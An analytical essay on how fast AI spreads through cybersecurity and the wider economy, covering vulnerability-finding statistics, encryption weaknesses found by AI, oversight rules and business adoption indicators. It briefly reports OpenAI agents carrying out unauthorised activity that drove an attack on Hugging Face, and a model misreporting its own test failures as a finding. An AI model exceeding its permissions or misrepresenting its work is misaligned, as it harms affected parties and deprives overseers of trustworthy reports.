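| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
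| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Over 80% of the possible flaws lacked an outside review, because checking them takes skilled people. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false alarms.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an even lower count, from VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. It may lag behind the patches, but even by Anthropic's higher figure, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

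Some of those reports probably didn't deserve a patch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service. The ledger also leaves out a lot of successful work. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use the model to fix their own products without adding an entry to the ledger. In May, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Large companies can assign staff to this work, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

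None of these figures counts installations, and a patch protects only the people who install it. Publishing one can even help attackers, who can study what it changes to work out the flaw. Suppose that half of the remaining users install a patch every h days, and attackers need t days to build an attack. The share of users still exposed when the attack is ready is:

2^(−t/h)

The numbers below are only illustrative.

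| Time attackers need | Still exposed if half update every 30 days | Still exposed if half update every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0.1% |
| 7 days | 85% | 20% |
| 1 day | 98% | 79% |

Automatic updates help greatly when attackers need a week or a month to exploit a flaw. If AI cuts that time to a day, most users will be exposed even with fast updates, and organisations will need other defences, such as keeping important systems off the internet.

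### How many flaws do attackers use?

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has stayed steady as the total has grown. The share may be lower for flaws that AI found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) put it at about 1% in July, and by November VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 recorded flaws it credits to Anthropic. So far, AI seems to have helped people more with finding flaws than with carrying out attacks.

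But if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws while the total grows, attacks increase. At 1.4%, they would exploit about 670 of 48,150 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that the number of exploitations had also grown by almost 100%. Google's study, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

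The share may also understate the danger, because it includes only detected attacks and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. A flaw in an obscure program counts the same as one in software that runs hospitals.

### The encryption announcement

Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve in practice. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption now used on the internet, while testing unreleased models. AI had been solving famous open problems for months, but these results mattered immediately to people with no interest in mathematics.

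The companies told the US government about the discoveries before telling the public. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The NSA, which breaks codes and protects secret US government networks, had also said in a joint statement with two other agencies on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

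A replacement, post-quantum cryptography, already existed. It relies on different mathematical problems, which researchers chose because they expect them to be hard even for a large quantum computer. The US standards body NIST published its first finished post-quantum standards in 2024. After assessing research reported by Anthropic, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in them. The delay was in diffusion, because organisations have to find every place where they use the old methods, then replace them without cutting off customers and suppliers who have not yet switched.

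A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why a finding can matter before anyone uses it in an attack. An organisation should worry if:

x + y > z

Here x is how many years an organization's data must stay secret, y is how many years it needs to switch to new encryption, and z is how many years it will take before somebody can break the old encryption. The sum of x and y matters because an attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it later. A clinic that needs ten years of secrecy and five years to switch is safe if z is 20. If a new discovery cuts z to eight, the clinic should have started switching seven years ago.

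The discovery changed people's estimates of z, and several organisations responded by trying to shorten y. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged those running the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the call.

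Some of this would have happened anyway. Governments were already moving in the same direction because they feared quantum computers, and President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the switch. The companies' new deadline is the clearest effect of the discovery itself.

The announcement sped up a decision, but the protection still depends on ordinary diffusion, as engineers replace software in one organisation after another. Other researchers, including hostile ones, now know that there is something to find. However, in July the cryptographer Matthew Green had called this an ideal time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world was already moving to new algorithms and could test them before depending on them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

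### Resilience and access for defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor propose meeting such threats with resilience, which means preparing institutions to withstand and adapt to harm they can't predict or prevent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so keeping the models away from attackers or training them to behave well cannot be enough.

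Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and may get them first. OpenAI said in September that it would initially limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic widened defenders' access to its models in October, but experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* say that fixing flaws remains the bottleneck. Early access helps most with finding flaws, which is already the fastest step. It would help more if the models could also write patches that maintainers trusted enough to accept without a long review.

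Defenders may not keep their lead for long. More than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Some of these companies sell the defences they recommend, but Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument gives a reason to take the warning seriously. If hospitals and water companies are slow to adopt new technology, they will be slow to adopt defences too.

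### Rules before release

A rule that applies only when a company releases a model can still do a lot of good by requiring filters, limiting the most dangerous abilities to trusted users and making companies watch for misuse. But it would not have covered the OpenAI model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release that model.

Both companies have since tightened their procedures. OpenAI is isolating tests more strictly, monitoring agents' reasoning more closely and setting requirements for a model's behaviour throughout its development. Anthropic now sets conditions for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents clearly violate people's intentions and to have the most serious ones investigated.

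The OpenAI investigation shows why the company involved should not set the scope of such an inquiry. OpenAI limited it to 7–13 July, although the agents' unauthorised activity began in May and continued until 19 July. Anthropic has agreed to let METR look beyond the dates of Anthropic's incidents.

These rules would make more sense if they started when a model can reach real systems rather than when it goes on sale. A company could then train a model with few restrictions in a properly isolated environment, but would need live monitoring and a plan for warning victims before running it anywhere it might get out. Banning dangerous tests altogether would be a mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in encryption through such tests.

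## Businesses across the economy: measuring each stage separately

Attackers can do harm before most people have adopted AI, but an economy becomes more productive only as businesses use it. By late 2026, indicators differed widely between stages. The length of software tasks that models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, while nine in ten executives in a large survey said AI had not affected their firm's productivity.

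| Stage | What the indicator counts | Earlier | Latest | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Length of software task a model completes half the time | A few minutes (2023); about 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) | Messy work; reliability above 50% |
| Innovation | Share of an employer's standards the best model meets on real tasks | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) | Other employers; time spent on corrections |
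| Innovation | Groups of easy questions a top model gets entirely right | – | 86% (November 2026) | Long tasks |
| Early adoption | UK firms with 10 or more staff that use AI | 12% (September 2023) | 35% (June 2026) | How much they use it |
| Early adoption | Text generated by ChatGPT Enterprise, with June 2025 as 1 | 1 | 7 (March 2026) | Rival products; what the text is worth |
| Adaptation | Kinds of AI per UK firm that uses any | 1.4 (September 2023) | 1.6 (June 2026) | How deeply a firm uses each kind |
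| Adaptation | Executives who report no effect on productivity | – | 89% (winter 2025–26) | Effects of newer models |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods to improve faster than businesses change, and so far they have. But each indicator has weaknesses, so the gap could be larger or smaller than it looks.

### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

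P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the horizon, where P is one half, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

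A firm could not leave such a model alone with 27 hours of work, because by definition it fails half the time on tasks of that length. If it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long, or 5.4 hours, the same curve gives 99% success only on tasks of about 8 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so the 8 minutes only illustrates how much shorter the tasks may have to be when a firm needs high reliability.

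Some of the failures are predictable, which makes them less costly to a firm. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This puts it between Narayanan's two cases, an agent that always fails at certain tasks and one that fails at random. A firm could therefore learn to give it some of these tasks and keep others.

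METR's tasks are also better defined than most jobs. They mostly involve software, they come with full instructions, and a computer can score them. METR likens the times people took on them to those of a new employee, who lacks the background a long-serving colleague would have. It also found that agents did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

The November update added some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the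 weakness may not last.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about how general the progress is. Progress on three of its four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, but all three rely heavily on programming or mathematics. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

The series has breaks too. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. With the new set, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. By May that set was also too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

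In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that these charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares them with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs in the companies' own research. He estimates that benchmark horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. By his figures, OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes.

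Naam had to extrapolate the benchmark horizons from a different index, and staff may give models some tasks that nobody could complete. Even if the true ratio were only ten, the gap would be striking, because few organisations are better placed than OpenAI to get good work out of its models.

### From a high score to acceptable work

An uplift study would be the natural way to measure the product stage, but METR found in its trials with programmers that it has become hard to recruit people who will work without AI. Epoch AI has instead given models the work of its own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand as it would grade an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average in October.

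A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a firm using that index to choose between them would have missed the 17-point difference. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard on any task.

A model that scores 65% may have met the easier requirements, so the score does not mean it has done 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion, however good the rest of it was.

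The value of such work can jump once it becomes good enough. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. If an AI draft needs two hours of checking and five of repairs, the employee saves three hours. If the draft reliably meets the standard, the employee might save nine. The last few points of improvement in the score could therefore affect a company's accounts much more than a rise from 65% to 82%, which might change little. This is a reason to expect sudden gains in some jobs after years of small ones.

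Epoch has already crossed this threshold with one task. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that step and removed it from the test. This makes sense for a test of what models still can't do, but it means that "no task automated" will remain true however many tasks Epoch hands over. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires counting the removed tasks too.

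*Humanity's First Exam* measures reliability on much simpler work. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from questions that some model had got wrong and wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of individual questions correctly, but on average they got all four variants right in only 86% of groups.

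If errors are random, a model that answers 97% of questions correctly will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97^4). The measured figure is close to that, and each of the top five models solved at least one question in every group. A correct answer to one question therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer to a close variant.

Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a firm that processes only text faces less risk. Using a cheaper model may increase the risk, because the weakest models scored up to 80 points lower when they had to get all four questions in a group right than when they had to get at least one right.

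### Why adoption estimates differ so much

Published estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten. Timing can't explain most of this spread, because two of the best surveys took place in the same months and one result is almost four times the other.

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compared Census Bureau figures with those from the payments company Ramp and the consultancy McKinsey. The British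 figures come from the national statistics office, the ONS, and from Technopolis, a consultancy that did research for the government.

| Source | Share using AI | Period | Who is in the sample | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues (Census) | 18%; 32% weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | US firms, nationally representative | AI in at least one function |
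| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | November 2025–January 2026 | Executives in four countries | Any of several kinds of AI |
| Ramp | 55.9% | September 2026 | US businesses whose spending Ramp can see | A payment for AI that month |
| McKinsey | Nearly 90% | May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function |
| ONS | 35% | June 2026 | UK firms with 10 or more staff | At least one kind of AI |
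| Technopolis | 16% | February–May 2025 | 3,500 UK businesses | At least one kind of AI |

Part of the difference comes from counting firms rather than workers. In an economy with nine firms of 10 employees each and one firm of 110, if only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use it but 55% of employees work for a firm that does. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%. The 32% is the share of employees whose firms use AI, not necessarily the share who use it themselves.

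The weighting closes only about a quarter of the gap between the Census and the executives' survey. Much of the rest probably comes from differences between the questions. An executive might say their firm uses AI because one team makes pictures with it, while a person answering the Census might not count this as using AI in a business function. Executives who agree to answer questions about technology may also run more modern firms than those who decline, though the surveys' organisers worked with central banks to get high response rates.

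Ramp's figure excludes firms that use only free tools and includes firms that pay for subscriptions nobody uses. Ramp's customers, who chose a particular service for managing company spending, may also be quicker than most businesses to buy software. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Neither figure describes the average firm, but both are useful for following the same kind of business over time.

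In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its survey question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. A graph that joins the old and new answers would show a jump even if no firm had changed its use of AI. On the new question, 19.8% of firms reported using AI in early May 2026. Firms surveyed over the winter had expected the share to be approaching 22% by then.

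Comparisons between British surveys carry a similar risk. If the share of UK firms using AI doubled from 16% to 32% in a year, the logistic curve's adoption speed, k, would be about 0.9. The ONS's own series rose from 12% to 35% over 33 months, which gives a k of about 0.5. Both are much higher than the 0.14 for electric motors in factories. At a k of 0.5, half of UK firms with ten or more staff would be using AI by about autumn 2027.

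Workers often start using AI before their employers do. In the Census data, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. In Great Britain, 55% of employees told the ONS they used AI for work or education. In May 2026, 62% of Americans used generative AI for some purpose, though only about a quarter of them used it every day, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*.

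### How deeply firms use it

With a k of 0.5, the simple model of diffusion gave large economic effects within a decade. But it assumed that every adopter had already reorganised its work and was getting nearly the full benefit, and most firms that use AI are far from doing either.

Among American adopters, 57% use AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. British adopters use an average of 1.6 kinds of AI, up from 1.4 in 2023. The British average is a poor measure of how deeply firms use AI, because a firm that moves from summarising emails with a language model to running its customer service on one still uses only one kind.

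The ONS therefore began asking firms directly how much they use AI. In June 2026, 35% of firms with ten or more staff had adopted AI, but only 10% of those adopters said they used it extensively, or about 3.5% of all firms that size. If extensive use spreads with a k of 0.5, it will reach half of firms that size in under seven years. If it spreads as slowly as the electric motor did, that will take about 24 years. Nobody yet knows which is closer, because the ONS has asked the question only once.

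Executives themselves use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than 90% said AI had not changed employment at their firm in the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. Their answers, from the winter of 2025–26, mostly describe the effects of models much weaker than current ones.

Executives' own use of ChatGPT is a poor guide to how much their employees use it. Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career workers send it many more messages than senior ones, and that marketing staff send more than executives.

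The same usage records provide the best evidence that use is deepening quickly. The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of that growth came from firms that had already adopted it by June 2025. The text generated for those firms rose fourfold in nine months, doubling every four and a half months, which is not much slower than the growth in METR's time horizons.

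However, this indicator starts from a low base. The records also cover only workplaces that pay OpenAI for a centrally managed account, so they leave out staff who use personal accounts or a competitor's model. The American public companies in the records are larger and spend more on research than others. Above all, a firm that generates four times as much text may not get four times the benefit.

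Regulation is not the main reason firms give for holding back on AI. In the ONS survey, 41% of firms with ten or more staff reported no barrier to adoption in the previous three months. Firms that did report a barrier mentioned a lack of expertise or the cost more often than regulation. In earlier ONS research, one of the most common reasons was difficulty finding a use for AI. That could mean managers have yet to learn what existing products can do, or that nobody has built the product they need, as Evans argued about ChatGPT.

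*Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) describes companies that bought AI tools and then stopped making progress. One human resources executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the company had gained. Banks have held back because they might be liable if an AI agent bought something a customer did not want. An executive recruiter, who would benefit from the trend, said some companies have replaced 20 to 30% of their senior leaders to force a change.

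### From hours of use to productivity

Simple arithmetic shows why effects on the whole economy have been hard to see. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the estimate that generative AI took up 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours in 2024. If people produce 25% more in those hours, output per hour across the economy rises by between:

0.5% × 25% = 0.125% and 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%

People often call the 25% a time saving, which would make the effect slightly larger, at about 0.17% to 1.17%. A job that used to take four hours and now takes three saves 25% of the time but raises output per hour by a third. Either way, this is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, not an annual gain.

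Newer data suggest the upper end of the range is now more realistic. An executive's 1.5 hours are 3.75% of a 40-hour week, and if every worker used AI that much, the 25% gain would raise productivity by about 0.9%. In early 2026, 43% of American workers said they used generative AI for their job. If each of them used it for four hours a week, they would be using AI for 4.3% of all work hours, and the same 25% gain would raise productivity by about 1.1%.

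Hours of use are a less reliable measure when people use agents, because someone who spends ten minutes instructing an agent might receive work that would otherwise have taken two hours. The next table therefore varies how much people produce per hour they spend with AI.

| Share of work hours spent using AI | 25% more output in those hours | Twice the output | Five times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
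| 0.5% | 0.125% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 3.5% | 0.875% | 3.5% | 14% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 10% | 40% |

The right-hand column is too optimistic for most firms today because, as coding agents have shown, output from one step is worth little while it waits for somebody to do the next. But the table shows that productivity could grow considerably without people spending much more time on AI. The hours could even fall as agents improve.

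Executives expect larger effects than they have seen so far. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives predicted a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year. That would be welcome in countries where productivity has grown slowly, but it would be much smaller than the surge in American manufacturing in the 1920s.

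AI does not yet clearly show up in national productivity figures, according to Peck, and GDP growth is a poor substitute for them. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if no business ever uses the computers inside, so a construction boom is not evidence of diffusion.

Company accounts also show no clear gains so far. Peck quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found no increase in profit margins or revenue per worker at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. But 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed some increase in their organisation's earnings to AI. The two findings are compatible if the increases are small, or if some managers credit AI with improvements that would have happened anyway.

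A real gain could also exist without being visible in official productivity figures. An extra 0.9% spread over three years is 0.3 percentage points a year, and American productivity growth often varies by more than a percentage point from one year to the next. The figures may also understate growth while firms invest in reorganisation, as the J-curve implies.

### What would count against the thesis?

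Narayanan and Kapoor argued that figures such as ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months are weak evidence about diffusion, but they saw support for their view in the fact that few doctors asked chatbots for a second opinion. If they count both fast and slow adoption as normal, it is fair to ask what evidence would prove them wrong.

They can answer that these figures measure different things. Their thesis is consistent with people trying a free product quickly, but not with firms reorganising quickly or the economy changing within a few years because models have become more capable. Evidence about those later steps could refute it. But "decades" and "transform" are vague enough to cover many outcomes, so someone has to set numerical thresholds for them before the results are in.

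The small effects measured so far only weakly support the thesis, because people who expect rapid change later would not have been surprised by them. Suppose small effects by 2026 had a 95% chance under the slow view and a 60% chance under the fast view. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now give the slow view a probability of about 61%.

The readings below are for the end of 2029 and apply only if models keep improving quickly until then. If progress in methods stalls, slow economic change would not be evidence of how businesses respond to better AI.

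| Indicator | Favours change over decades | Favours much faster change |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Neither, by itself | Neither, by itself |
| Epoch AI's real-work test | Models still fall short on most tasks | Models meet the standard on nearly all, including those removed from the test |
| Groups of easy questions answered consistently | Under 95% | Over 99%, including on new questions |
| UK firms using any AI | Neither, by itself | Neither, by itself |
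| UK firms using AI extensively (3.5% in June 2026) | Under 10% | Over 40% |
| Productivity gain executives report for the previous three years | Under 2% | Over 6% |
| National productivity growth compared with the years before 2023 | Less than 0.5 points faster | At least 2 points faster for three years |

The thresholds are judgement calls, but the one for extensive use draws on the earlier cases. From 3.5% of firms in June 2026, extensive use would reach about 6% by the end of 2029 if it spread as fast as the electric motor did, 17% with a k of 0.5, and 71% if it spread as fast as coding agents did among programmers. A result between 10% and 40% would not settle the argument.

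Some combinations of measurements matter more than any single one. If models pass the real-work test but extensive use stays below 10%, the delay must be in diffusion, which would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor. If models pass and extensive use jumps within a year or two, better models will have shortened the stage that was expected to be slow. If models keep failing the test, small economic effects would mostly reflect products that aren't good enough, and the claim about slow organisations would remain untested.

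A more direct test would measure how long firms take to respond to each new generation of models. The ONS or the Census Bureau could pick a capability, date the first product that made it usable, and record when a quarter of firms relied on it. If the gap was three years for both a capability from 2024 and one from 2028, greater capability would not have sped up diffusion. If the gap fell to six months, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up their claim about rates, even if national productivity had not yet risen.

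### Why a single index would hide the answer

Combining these indicators into one index of AI progress could give very different economies the same score. In this example, each stage has a score out of 100, and the index is the average.

| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 80 | 50 |
| Products | 50 | 50 |
| Share of firms using AI | 40 | 40 |
| Depth of use | 10 | 40 |
| Index | 45 | 45 |

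In economy A, models are excellent and businesses have barely changed, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In economy B, businesses have reorganised around much weaker models. A government in economy A might spend money on training and helping firms redesign their work, while a government in economy B would gain more from better models. The index does not show this difference.

An index of growth rates would also mislead, because the fastest indicator would dominate it. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold a year. If no firm changed anything and the other three indicators stood still, an index that multiplied all four and took the fourth root would still rise by 78% a year.
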